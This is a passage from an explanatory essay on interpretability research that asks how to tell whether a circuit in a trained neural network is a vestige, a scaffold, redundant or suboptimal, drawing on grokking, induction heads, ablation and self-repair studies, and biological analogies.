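Later work supports the idea that the two circuits compete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that a theory based on how efficiently each circuit uses its weights correctly predicted "ungrokking". In ungrokking, a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorising when it is trained further on much less data. So which circuit becomes the leftover depends on the data as well as on which came first.

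It is less clear that weight decay is essential. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (methods that discourage overfitting). *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) reports grokking in all 24 runs with weight decay and in one of 24 without. But *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, mentions work that observed grokking with no regularisation. It also describes networks trained on data with a few corrupted examples, in which memorising and generalising parts coexisted. Memorising wrong answers lowers the training loss but doesn't help with the real task, so whether the part that does it counts as a leftover depends on which of the two one measures.

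Nobody seems to have tracked a comparable clean-up in a large language model. Nanda and colleagues could measure the old circuit only because they knew exactly which frequencies the new one used, and identifying those frequencies took a lot of manual work even in a one-layer model.

### Neurons that prefer one class

In image classifiers, some neurons respond strongly only to pictures of one class, such as cats. In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos tested whether classifiers need these neurons by adding a penalty that discouraged class selectivity during training. The penalty didn't hurt accuracy and could improve it. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that selectivity may therefore be a vestigial property that developed early in training, and that it "might even be holding the model back".

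Preventing selective neurons from forming shows that a network can do without them if it never had them. A network that already has them may still fail when a researcher ablates them, as yeast's proton pump fails without a protein that the ancestral pump didn't need. Prevention is the better test of whether selectivity is suboptimal, because it produces a network of the same design, trained on the same images, for comparison. But the penalty used to prevent selectivity can change other things about the network, so an improvement isn't necessarily due to the missing selectivity.

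Neither result shows that the neurons are a vestige, because a vestige must once have been useful. In 2023, Ranadive and colleagues looked for an early use in classifiers trained on ImageNet. They reported that selective neurons appear in the first few epochs and then mostly recede. Discouraging them early harmed the finished network, while discouraging them later made little difference. If this is right, class-selective neurons are a scaffold for early training, and those in a finished classifier are left over from it. Whether discouraging them helps a network would then depend on the timing, and perhaps on the network.

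This candidate best fits the everyday idea of a leftover, but the evidence comes from image classifiers. A language model has no fixed set of classes for its neurons to respond selectively to, so the result doesn't carry over directly.

### Neurons that share features by chance

Other neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is that this is useful compression. A network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so features that rarely occur together share one.

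Lecomte and colleagues proposed a second explanation in 2023. Even when a network has plenty of neurons, its random initial weights sometimes connect two unrelated features most strongly to the same neuron, and training can then strengthen both connections. They called the result incidental polysemanticity (a "polysemantic" neuron has several meanings).

A simple calculation shows how common such accidents could be. Suppose each of $n$ features ends up on whichever of $m$ neurons happened to favour it most at the start. The expected number of pairs that share a neuron is

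$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}.$$

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features share a neuron, even though at least 900 neurons are unused. With 1,000 features, reducing the expected number of such pairs to one would take about 500,000 neurons. Adding neurons therefore reduces accidental sharing only slowly, so finding shared neurons in a wide network isn't proof that the network had too few neurons for its features.

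Incidental sharing is contingent because a different seed would pair different features, and it is a by-product because training never favoured the sharing itself. It may also be suboptimal, depending on whether the network ever confuses the two features. Retraining with new seeds could help distinguish chance from compression as the explanation for sharing. Chance should produce different pairs each time, while compression should keep favouring features that rarely occur together.

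The evidence for incidental sharing comes from toy models. Both explanations can be true of the same network. Compression may well matter more in language models, which must represent an enormous number of things.

### A cell type that helps a network learn

A recent toy model comes closer to testing scaffolding. Von Economo neurons are large, fast cells found mainly in two regions of the human brain, and one form of dementia destroys them early. In *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition*, Keskin (2026) added 40 cells loosely based on them to a network of 2,000 others. Unlike most artificial networks, this one passes signals as brief spikes. The 2,000 ordinary cells feed back into one another, while the 40 added cells connect the input directly to the output. Despite the paper's title, the task was only to tell busy spike patterns from quiet ones.

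Of the 50 networks with the special cells, 49 learned the task, compared with 35 of 50 without them. Those 35 were almost as accurate as the 49, at 98.6 per cent against 99.0. Keskin then trained 20 networks with the special cells and switched the cells off afterwards. Sixteen were unaffected, three got slightly worse, and one fell from 98.9 per cent accuracy to 62.0.

Keskin calls the cells an acquisition scaffold, and the name fits most of these networks if "needed" means needed for reliable learning, since 35 networks learned without them. The network that collapsed had come to depend on them. However, the network's designer put the cells there, so the experiment shows that a part can be useful only during training, but not that gradient descent creates such parts.

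Two results also cast doubt on the size of the effect. In another experiment, Keskin removed the special cells at different times during training. None of the 13 networks that lost them at the start failed, although the first experiment's 30 per cent failure rate would lead one to expect about four failures. At that rate, all 13 would succeed only about 1 per cent of the time. In the first experiment, Keskin reports that just two of the first 25 seeds failed without the special cells, which leaves 13 failures among the other 25. A split that uneven would arise by chance less than once in 500 times, so something other than the missing cells may have differed between the two halves.

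Keskin also didn't test ordinary direct connections from input to output. These might have helped just as much, since engineers use such shortcuts to make deep networks easier to train. If so, the scaffold would be the shortcut itself, and the cell type would matter little.

### In-context learning that fades

Language models can learn a task from examples in their prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that small transformers can gain this ability and then lose it. Researchers had generally assumed that models keep it.

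Each training example consisted of eight labeled handwritten characters, followed by a ninth for the network to label. Three of the eight belonged to the same class as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. But each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorize the labels. To find out which it was doing, the team tested it with new labels, 0 and 1, which were reassigned in every prompt so that only a network that used the examples in the prompt could do better than guessing.

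The networks learned to use the prompt and then gradually stopped, while their training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same set-up stopped after 500,000 steps, before the ability had peaked, whereas most of the new runs were meant to last 50 million. Making the networks deeper had no consistent effect, but wider ones lost the ability more slowly. L2 regularisation, which favours small weights much as weight decay does, seemed to keep networks from losing the ability. A preference for small weights therefore preserves the earlier strategy here, although it removes the earlier strategy in grokking. In both cases, the strategy that needs smaller weights survives.

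In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) looked inside a smaller network with two layers of eight attention heads each. The network's final strategy was a hybrid. It had memorized the labels, but it gave the right one only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt.

In-context learning in this network relied on two kinds of head. Heads in the first layer marked each label with the character just before it. Heads in the second layer, called induction heads, found a character like the one to be labeled and copied the label that came after it. When the strategy changed, the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous position to attending to their own, while the second layer hardly changed. The team confirmed that the second layer had stayed much the same by putting its final version into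 earlier versions of the network. Those from after the first plateau behaved just as they had with their own second layers. The induction heads had acquired a new use, as herons' wings did when the birds began to shade the water with them.

In the two-layer network, the second layer's dependence on the first looks like a leftover, because a single-layer network can learn the final strategy. When the team cut the first layer's influence on where the second layer attended, accuracy fell from 98.7 to 57.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Cutting its influence on what the second layer copied reduced accuracy to 59.3 per cent. This resembles needless dependence in organisms, but the first layer may be helping, for example by turning each label into a form that is easier to match with a character. The dependence might also have arisen without any in-context learning beforehand. Ablating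 the first layer of a two-layer network that had only ever learned the final strategy would test this.

In-context learning came before the final, hybrid strategy, but the experiments suggest that the hybrid strategy helped in-context learning more than the reverse. Networks could learn the hybrid strategy from data on which in-context learning was no use. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a fresh network got stuck for a long time, but it learned quickly when the team gave it a second layer from a network that had ended up using the hybrid strategy. Even a second layer from a network that had never used in-context learning worked, as long as the team took it after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences.

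A small mathematical model reproduces this mixture of help and rivalry:

$$L=\Big(\lVert a^*b^*c^*-abc\rVert^2+\mu\Big)\,\lVert d^*b^*c^*-dbc\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert ad\rVert^2.$$

Each letter is a list of numbers that training adjusts, and an asterisk marks its correct value. The products multiply every entry of one list by every entry of the others. In-context learning needs $a$, $b$ and $c$, while the hybrid needs $d$, $b$ and $c$, so progress on $b$ and $c$ helps both. The list $d$ is eight times as long as $a$ and takes longer to learn, so in-context learning develops faster at first. But even when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all correct, the small number $\mu$ keeps the first bracket above zero, so the loss can still fall as $d$ improves. The last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$, so $a$ eventually shrinks to zero.

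The model's behavior is weak evidence because the team built it to behave this way. But the model also predicts that if $\mu$ were zero, in-context learning would have no disadvantage and should last. When the team tried to remove the disadvantage by making the matching character in the prompt identical to the query image, in-context learning persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer one.

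In-context learning in these networks is therefore best described as a working mechanism that training later dismantled, reusing its parts. Neither study tested large language models, and the available evidence gives little reason to think that they lose the ability. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters kept getting better at tasks explained by examples. Their scores declined on a different measure, how much better a model predicts late words in a text than early ones, because predictions of early words had improved more. Anyone relying on that measure alone could have mistaken the improvement for a loss.

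### Induction heads that change jobs

Induction heads also form in full-sized language models. If "Mrs Dalloway" appears in a text and "Mrs" later appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier "Dalloway" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads contribute greatly to in-context learning in general, not just to literal copying. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) described heads that carry a compact code for a task, such as "give the opposite". Adding that code to a model's activations can make the model do the task without examples.

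Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a head for induction, they showed the model 50 random tokens twice and measured how much attention the head gave to the token that had followed each one the first time. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer explained the task. They then replaced one head's activity with its average on proper prompts:

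$$S_{\text{FV}} = P(\text{right answer, head replaced}) - P(\text{right answer, head unchanged}).$$

A high score means that this head alone brings back some of the information that the shuffling destroyed.

Yin and Steinhardt then traced the heads through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had begun with induction scores as high as those of specialised induction heads, and these scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers never saw a function-vector head become an induction head.

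One proposed explanation is that induction may be an early version of the function-vector mechanism, and that training replaces induction once something better is available. This fits the order in which the two mechanisms appear, but some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Another is that a function-vector head may still do induction alongside other work, and its induction score may fall because its attention is now divided. This is harder to reconcile with the finding that ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores greatly reduces performance.

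*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) suggests that the two mechanisms may not be fully separate in Gemma 2-2B. It examined how the model continues abstract patterns such as ABA, in which the third item repeats the first. In prompts without examples, adding a function vector raised accuracy on ABA from 1 to 86 per cent. When seven heads that perform a more abstract kind of induction were ablated, the vector raised accuracy only to 65 per cent. Ablating the same heads made no difference on a second pattern, ABB. So a function vector can partly or fully replace the output of these heads, depending on the pattern.

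On either explanation, a head that has moved from copying to carrying a task code still has a function, so it isn't a vestige. It is more like a penguin's flipper, which evolved from a wing used for flying and is now used for swimming.

Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction makes the later mechanism easier to learn, which would make induction something like a scaffold. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports evidence against a strong version of this. Its models were trained without counting their errors on tokens that an induction head could predict, which removed most of the reward for copying. They developed fewer and weaker induction heads but still learned tasks whose answers did not appear in the prompt. Some induction heads remained, so a few may still be necessary.

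Induction heads that never became function-vector heads are better candidates for useless leftovers. Yin and Steinhardt found that in models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads hurt performance on example-based tasks about as much as ablating random heads. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) found that ablating the strongest induction heads did more harm than ablating random ones. Yin and Steinhardt also saw this before they spared heads that scored highly on both induction and function-vector measures, so some of the harm may come from heads with both roles.

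Even if pure induction heads contribute nothing to these tasks, they are still useful to the model. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating them had a larger effect than ablating function-vector heads on how much earlier text helps the model predict later text. Using earlier text this way is much closer to what training rewards than these tasks are, which explains why the heads persist.

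Some heads stop doing induction altogether. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examined checkpoints of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, and found that all three could do induction early in training, but the heads responsible changed substantially afterwards. Some of the heads that dropped out had been among the strongest. A low induction score shows only that a head has stopped copying in this way. Some of these heads may now carry function vectors, and others may do nothing the model needs.

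## How to test whether a circuit does nothing

To test whether a component does nothing, a researcher first has to decide what counts as doing something. Philosophers of biology offer two answers.

### Two meanings of function

A part's *causal role* is what it contributes now to something the whole system does. Its *selected effect* is the effect that led selection to build and keep it. Pumping blood is the heart's selected effect, because ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more offspring. The heart's thumping sound plays a causal role in a doctor's diagnosis, but hearts did not evolve to make it.

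In 2012, ENCODE, a large survey of human DNA, reported that about 80 per cent of the genome had a biochemical function, meaning roughly that some measurable activity takes place there. Critics replied that much of this activity makes no difference to survival or reproduction, so selection can't be maintaining it. The two sides disagreed largely because they meant different things by "function".

In a neural network, a component's causal role is the difference it makes to the outputs on a given set of inputs. Its selected effect is the reduction in loss that led gradient descent to strengthen its weights and that still stops weight decay from shrinking them. The claim that a component is useless is about its causal role, while calling it a vestige also implies that it once had a selected effect and lost it. Ablating parts of a finished network can measure only causal role, and even that is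 difficult.

### What the final checkpoint can't show

The tawny-flanked prinia, a small African bird, lays eggs with swirls, speckles and colours that differ from one bird to the next. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton suggested that the markings help a prinia tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. European scientists had taken them for camouflage. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra compares the camouflage explanation to much of interpretability research, where people find a pattern in a trained model and think of a plausible use for it.

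Comparisons supported Swynnerton's idea. The species that such parasites favour have more individual egg markings than other nesting birds, and the markings are more elaborate on continents where the parasites have a longer history. The best evidence of a selected effect comes from a host species that spread to an island without parasites, because its eggs gradually lost their intricate markings once the proposed reason for them was gone.

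Saphra's main argument is that someone who studies only the final checkpoint can't tell a vestige from a working part, even by ablating it. Suppose a model relies on a few attention heads early in training and later develops a better method. The old heads still add 3 to some internal score, and other components have learned to subtract 3. If a researcher ablates the heads, the other components still subtract 3, so the score is too low and the model performs worse. The heads look important, although the model no longer uses what they compute. Ablation can also make a part look unimportant even though the model needed it earlier in training to reach its final state. In The Gradient, Saphra recommends repeating any analysis on several checkpoints, which takes little extra effort.

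The argument shows that this mistake can happen, but not how often. Weight decay should make it less common in long training runs, because a signal and the signal that cancels it can shrink together without raising the loss.

### Heads that follow grammar

Saphra's test case is a group of attention heads in BERT that link grammatically related words. When the model fills in the missing verb in a sentence about a bird that builds nests, one head attends mostly to the subject, "bird", and another to the object, "nests". In 2019, Clark and colleagues showed that the attention of such heads matches grammatical structure, and Voita and colleagues showed that removing them does more damage than removing other heads. By Saphra's argument, neither result rules out that such heads are by-products or vestiges.

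*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) compared 25 copies of BERT trained from different seeds. Each copy received a structure score, which measured how often the best attention head for each grammatical relation picked out the right word. The structure score had no significant correlation with the model's loss or with its accuracy on BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers "These patients do respect themselves" to "These patients do respect himself". The paper reports R² values of −2,821 and −317, but squared correlations must lie between 0 and 1, so the plotted scores are better evidence than these numbers. The result is only weak evidence against the heads' importance, since the 25 models may have been too similar for a difference to show.

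The team then trained BERT again from three seeds and followed each run. The structure score jumped about 20,000 steps into training, just as the loss began to fall steeply. Accuracy on the grammar test jumped soon afterwards. We would expect this order if grammatical skill depends on the heads, but some other change could have caused both jumps.

To test for cause and effect, Chen and colleagues changed what training rewards:

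$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum \gamma(i,j).$$

Here $L_{\text{words}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting missing words, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the most attention any head assigns between two grammatically linked words, $i$ and $j$. A positive $\lambda$ discourages such attention and a negative one encourages it. This $\lambda$ is unrelated to weight decay. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of other language tasks that the team fine-tuned each model on.

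| Grammatical attention | Loss | Grammar test | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Discouraging the heads throughout prevented the jump in structure and lowered the grammar score (guessing would give 0.5). Encouraging them made both jumps happen earlier but didn't improve the final grammar score, and made the model much worse at predicting words. So the model needs some of this structure to learn grammar well, but forcing it to have more is harmful.

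Delaying the heads briefly helped the model slightly, but the advantage was no longer significant in longer runs. Chen and colleagues think the heads compete with another strategy, which develops about 6,000 steps into training when the heads are penalized. After a long enough delay, the sudden jump in structure never came, even though the team had removed the penalty. Whether the heads form therefore depends on what happens early in training.

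These experiments are much stronger evidence than ablation alone, but they leave two doubts. The first is that the penalty applies to attention between linked words in every head, so it may also stop other useful information from passing between those words. Chen and colleagues accept that something closely associated with the structure could be responsible. The second doubt is that they discouraged the heads from the start of training, which tests whether a model needs them to learn. The heads could still be a scaffold that the finished model no longer uses. Discouraging them only after the model had learned grammar would help to settle this. If the grammar score held up, the scaffold explanation would be right. Voita's result suggests that finished models still use the heads, but Saphra's argument calls this kind of evidence into question.

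### When ablation changes nothing

Ablating a component may have little effect because other parts of the network make up for its absence. Researchers detect this self-repair by comparing the component's direct effect with the effect of ablating it. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a component's direct effect is the amount its own output raises or lowers a token's logit. If a component raises the right token's logit by 0.5 and nothing else changes, ablating it should lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has restored 0.3.

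*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 caused those in layer 20 to contribute more. Late feedforward blocks, which normally reduce the score of the model's top-ranked token, also compensated by reducing it less when attention no longer promoted it. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Ablation alone would therefore underestimate such a layer's direct contribution by a factor of about three.

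Self-repair also happens on ordinary text and after the loss of a single head. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated the heads in Pythia-1B one at a time on a million tokens of its training data and found that the model partly compensated for many of them. Compensation varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model hardly compensated, and sometimes it overcompensated, so its score for the right token went up.

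Pythia-1B even compensated for heads in its last layer, which have no attention or feedforward layer after them. The explanation is the final normalisation step, which divides the model's internal list of numbers by a measure of its size, $S$. Removing a head usually makes the list smaller, so the division shrinks everything else less than before. If $S'$ is the new size and $D$ is the head's direct effect, the right token's logit changes by about

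$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} - \frac{S}{S'}\,D.$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. More than half of the expected drop disappears even though no other component behaves differently, so self-repair isn't always a sign of redundancy. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair.

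In other cases the network has a real substitute for the ablated part. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model prefers the right name 99.3 per cent of the time. Three attention heads do most of the final copying of "Mary". When the team ablated them, other heads that normally don't copy the name began to do so. Anyone who ablated only these backup heads could easily conclude that they do nothing for this task.

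Wang and colleagues saw something similar in the feedforward blocks. The model still did the task well when they ablated any single block other than the first, but it failed when they ablated all the blocks after the first together.

The function of backup heads is unclear, because nobody ablates heads during normal use. McGrath and colleagues remark that the ability to compensate looks like a waste of parameters. Wang and colleagues had suspected that it came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. But the 7-billion-parameter model compensated even though its developers had trained it without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training steps may occasionally break a component by accident, which would make some ability to compensate useful. If that is wrong,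 self-repair may be a by-product that has an effect only in researchers' experiments.

A component can also seem useless because the test inputs don't include the cases where it matters. Suppose a head matters on one input in 10,000. A test on 1,000 random inputs has a 90 per cent chance of missing every such case, and it takes about 30,000 inputs to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Averaging also hides the effect. If ablation raises the loss by 2 on only those rare inputs, the average loss rises by 0.0002. Rushing and Nanda addressed this by focusing on the 2 per cent of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect.

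Narrow tests can even make a useful part look harmful. Two heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the right name, so the model does better on this task without their direct contribution. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads stop the model from being too confident, which would help when its guess is wrong. For example, giving the right token a probability of 1 per cent produces twice as much loss as giving it 10 per cent. Whether the two heads help overall depends on how often the model would otherwise be confidently wrong, which is hard to measure on sentences that it nearly always gets right.

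### When ablation does damage

Ablation can also do damage that has little to do with the component's function. If a researcher sets a component's output to zero, later components may behave erratically because they receive a combination of signals that never occurred during training.

Wang and colleagues found that replacing a component's activity with zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on its average output. They instead replaced a head's activity with its average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. The head's output could then still indicate that a name had occurred, but not which name. If replacing a component's activity with zeros harms performance but replacing it with a suitable average doesn't, the component may contribute only a constant on those inputs.

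Replacing a head's output with zeros can also make a useful head look harmful. Rushing and Nanda saw this with a last-layer head in a smaller model, Pythia-160M. Zeroing its output sometimes raised the right token's logit, even when the head had been adding to it, because the list shrank so much that normalisation boosted everything else. For a second head in that layer, they measured how often ablation caused any such boost on the head's most important tokens. It did so on 100 per cent of them with zeros, 99 per cent with averages and 91 per cent with activity from unrelated text.

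Replacement activity taken from unrelated text has realistic values, but the result depends on the choice of text. McGrath and colleagues used 15 replacement prompts because the effects of single replacements varied so much.

Even when an ablation is perfectly clean, the damage it causes may come from the cancelled signals Saphra describes, or from the kind of needless dependence that constructive neutral evolution produces.

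### A chip with seemingly disconnected parts

An evolved electronic circuit shows how badly a wiring diagram can mislead. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used artificial evolution to configure 100 cells in one corner of a reprogrammable chip. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock or any outside parts. A computer started with 50 random configurations, tested each on the real chip, and bred the next generation mostly from the better ones, with mutations. The best circuit appeared to work perfectly after about 4,100 generations, and the full run of about 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

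Thompson then traced the wires and found that only about half of the cells had any path to the output. To find which cells mattered, a program repeatedly picked one at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and left it fixed if the circuit still worked as well. This left 32 cells that the circuit needed. Some of them had no wired path to the output, yet fixing one of these severely damaged the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

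The diagram therefore connected many cells that did nothing and left out a few that mattered. Testing cells one at a time wasn't enough either. In one corner of the circuit, holding any single cell constant had an effect too small for the program to detect, but by the time it had done this to all of them, the circuit was noticeably worse. Thompson had to finish the test by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. The same can happen in a neural network. If noise hides any change smaller than 1 per cent, ten components that each contribute half a per cent will all look useless, even though removing them all might reduce performance by 5 per cent.

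The parts of a neural network can affect each other through normalisation, a hidden route comparable to a shared power supply in a physical circuit. A head in the last layer has no later component to send information to, but it changes how much every other component contributes to the output by changing the magnitude of the vector they all add to. Researchers often leave normalisation out of their circuit diagrams or treat it as a technicality.

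### A search that found almost no backup

Some circuits have no substitute. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how models predict whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person, such as an engineer, and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a thing, such as a storm. They used GPT-2 small and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and analysed only the sentence pairs that a model got right, which was just under half.

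The team ranked the connections between components by their estimated importance. To test a set of connections, they ran the model on the "flooded" sentence but gave those connections the activity they had on the "inspected" one. If $m$ is the model's preference for a person over a thing, the faithfulness of the set is

$$F = \frac{m_{\text{mixed}} - m_{\text{flooded}}}{m_{\text{inspected}} - m_{\text{flooded}}}.$$

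A score of 1 means these connections carry the whole difference between the two sentences, and 0 means they carry none of it. Qwen 3 4B reached 0.85 with 1.74 per cent of its connections, while the other models needed 7 to 13 per cent.

Ablating the 20 most important connections reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in all four models. Ablating the most damaging alternative set of 20 that the team found left it at 0.58. The team then removed the entire circuit and searched the remaining connections for a replacement, the best of which scored 0.00043. When they removed only the top 20 connections, the best replacement scored 0.056.

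This is good evidence against a compact backup circuit for this task. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that a backup could be spread over a much larger set of connections, or that a different measure or set of sentences might reveal one. In all four models, the route from the input into the first feedforward block was also among the most important, so they probably removed it. A backup in the later layers that needed information from that route would then have failed too. Removing only later connections would be a better test for such a backup.

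The result is consistent with the studies of self-repair. McGrath and colleagues removed one layer's attention at a time, which left most of the network in place to compensate.

### Whether training still maintains a component

Birds on islands without parasites lost their egg markings because selection no longer maintained them. Weight decay makes it possible to ask whether training still maintains part of a network. With ordinary gradient descent and plain L2 decay, each step changes a weight $w$ by

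$$\Delta w = -\eta\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} + \lambda w\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is again the strength of the decay. If the weight has settled at a steady value, the two terms in the bracket must cancel on average:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = -\lambda w.$$

Suppose a weight is 0.3 and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The weight stays constant only if its slope is −0.03, which means that the loss would rise if the weight shrank. If its slope is close to zero when averaged over the training data, nothing counteracts the decay, so the weight is shrinking toward zero and is still sizeable only because training hasn't run long enough. This follows from the update rule and is not an established test.

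Single weights are noisy, so it would be better to add up the weights $w_i$ of a whole component:

$$R = -\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\partial L/\partial w_i}{\lambda\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If $R$ is near 1, the loss is maintaining the component against decay. If $R$ is near 0, the component is fading, and if $R$ is negative, the loss is helping to shrink it. Measuring $R$ leaves the network intact, so it avoids the abnormal activity and large compensating changes that follow an ablation. $R$ also weights rare inputs by how often they occur in training. A backup head with no other function should have an $R$ near 0, unless having a backup affects the training loss.

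The test has several limits. Many language models, including Chen and colleagues' copies of BERT, use a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately. The balance is then between $-\lambda w$ and the average slope divided by its typical size, so a researcher needs the optimiser's running averages as well as the slopes. The test fails when normalisation cancels out the weights' overall scale, because the numerator is then always zero, however useful the component is. Near the end of training, the learning rate may fall too quickly for useful weights to settle, so only large departures from 1 are informative. A component that the network depends on needlessly will still have an $R$ near 1, because the loss would rise if it shrank.

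### An order for the tests

No single test is enough to show that a circuit does nothing, but each can rule out some explanations that the others leave open. It makes sense to start with the one that takes the least work.

1. Ablate the component in several ways, using zeros, suitable averages and activity from unrelated inputs. If the methods disagree, find out why before drawing any conclusion.
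2. Repeat the ablations on a broad sample of text, and then on the inputs where the component is most active.
3. Ablate the component together with others that might stand in for it. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, so it helps to begin with the components whose contributions grow when the first one is gone.
4. Run the same ablations on earlier checkpoints. A vestige should matter at first and then stop mattering.
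5. Remove the component, keep it from growing back, and retrain the network briefly. Give an intact copy the same extra training for comparison. If the damage came from leftover signals that no longer cancelled, the network should recover quickly.
6. Train a new network in which the component can't form, as Leavitt and Morcos did with class-selective neurons.
7. Train several networks with different seeds and see whether the component forms in all of them.

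Recovery after retraining doesn't establish that the removed circuit was unnecessary, because the network may have rebuilt the missing mechanism elsewhere. Researchers should look for a replacement before drawing that conclusion.

| Pattern of results | Most likely verdict | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation has an effect, on common or rare inputs, alone or with likely substitutes | Useless on those inputs | The tests missed a substitute or a rare case |
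| The same, but ablation did harm at an earlier checkpoint | Vestige | The component has a new job that the tests missed |
| No effect alone, a large effect together with another component | Redundant | Two effects too small to detect added up |
| Zeros do harm, but averages and unrelated activity don't | Supplies only a constant | The replacements kept some useful information |
| Ablation does harm, but brief retraining repairs it without a replacement | Needless dependence | The replacement is hard to find |
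| Ablating it at the end is harmless, but preventing it from forming does harm | Scaffold | Prevention blocked something else as well |
| Ablation and prevention both do lasting harm | Working part | A different mechanism might do the job better |
| It forms under some seeds but not others | Contingent, whatever the other results | The same mechanism formed elsewhere in the network |

Biologists can always think of another possible use to test for, but a network's training data are finite, so someone who has all of the data can measure how much a component affects the loss on them. That would nearly settle whether the component is useless for what training rewards, though it may still matter when users give the network inputs unlike any in the data.

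### Few models come with a history

Researchers can test earlier checkpoints only if someone saved them, and can compare seeds only if someone trained the same model several times. MultiBERTs, the collection that Chen and colleagues used, contains 25 runs of a model that is small by current standards, but only five include intermediate checkpoints. Those checkpoints were too far apart to show when the grammatical heads appeared, so Chen and colleagues had to train BERT again. Pythia has checkpoints for much larger models, up to several billion parameters.

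Outsiders rarely get checkpoints or repeat runs of the largest models. Training one can take months and cost a great deal of money, so its developer has little reason to train it again with a different seed, let alone with one attention head missing. If the developer publishes the final weights, outsiders can run the first three tests and perhaps a brief retraining. They can also estimate $R$ if they know the training data and weight decay settings, but developers often keep both private.

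## How to test whether a circuit is worse than it could be

A circuit can be essential to a network and still be a poor way of doing its job. Ablation can't detect this, because it compares the circuit with having no circuit at all. Anyone who claims that a circuit is suboptimal has to say what it is worse at, and produce something better that would fit in the same network.

### Choosing a measure

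Which of two circuits ranks higher can depend on the measure. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) studied networks that predict strings such as aaabbb, where the number of b's has to match the number of a's. They built a small network by hand that counts correctly however long the string is. They then trained networks of the same design on strings with at most 21 a's, using 3,360 combinations of settings and seeds. The best trained network handled every string with up to 72 a's, but at 73 it began to accept strings that were one b short.

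| Measure | Hand-built network | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on strings with up to 1,500 a's | 100% | 77.3% |
| Prediction loss in training | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Loss plus a penalty on squared weights | about 37,200 | about 42 |
| Description length in bits | about 3,920 | about 5,880 |

The last three rows give the lowest values that Lan and colleagues found close to each network. Description length is roughly the number of bits needed to write the network down. The hand-built network scores very badly on the third measure because it uses weights of 127 and 254 to switch its gates fully on or off. The trained network is therefore suboptimal as a counter, but much better than the hand-built one if you penalise large weights.

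A smaller circuit can also take longer to compute or be less robust. The backup heads in GPT-2 look wasteful when judged by parameter count, but less so when judged by how well the model withstands damage.

### Which alternatives count

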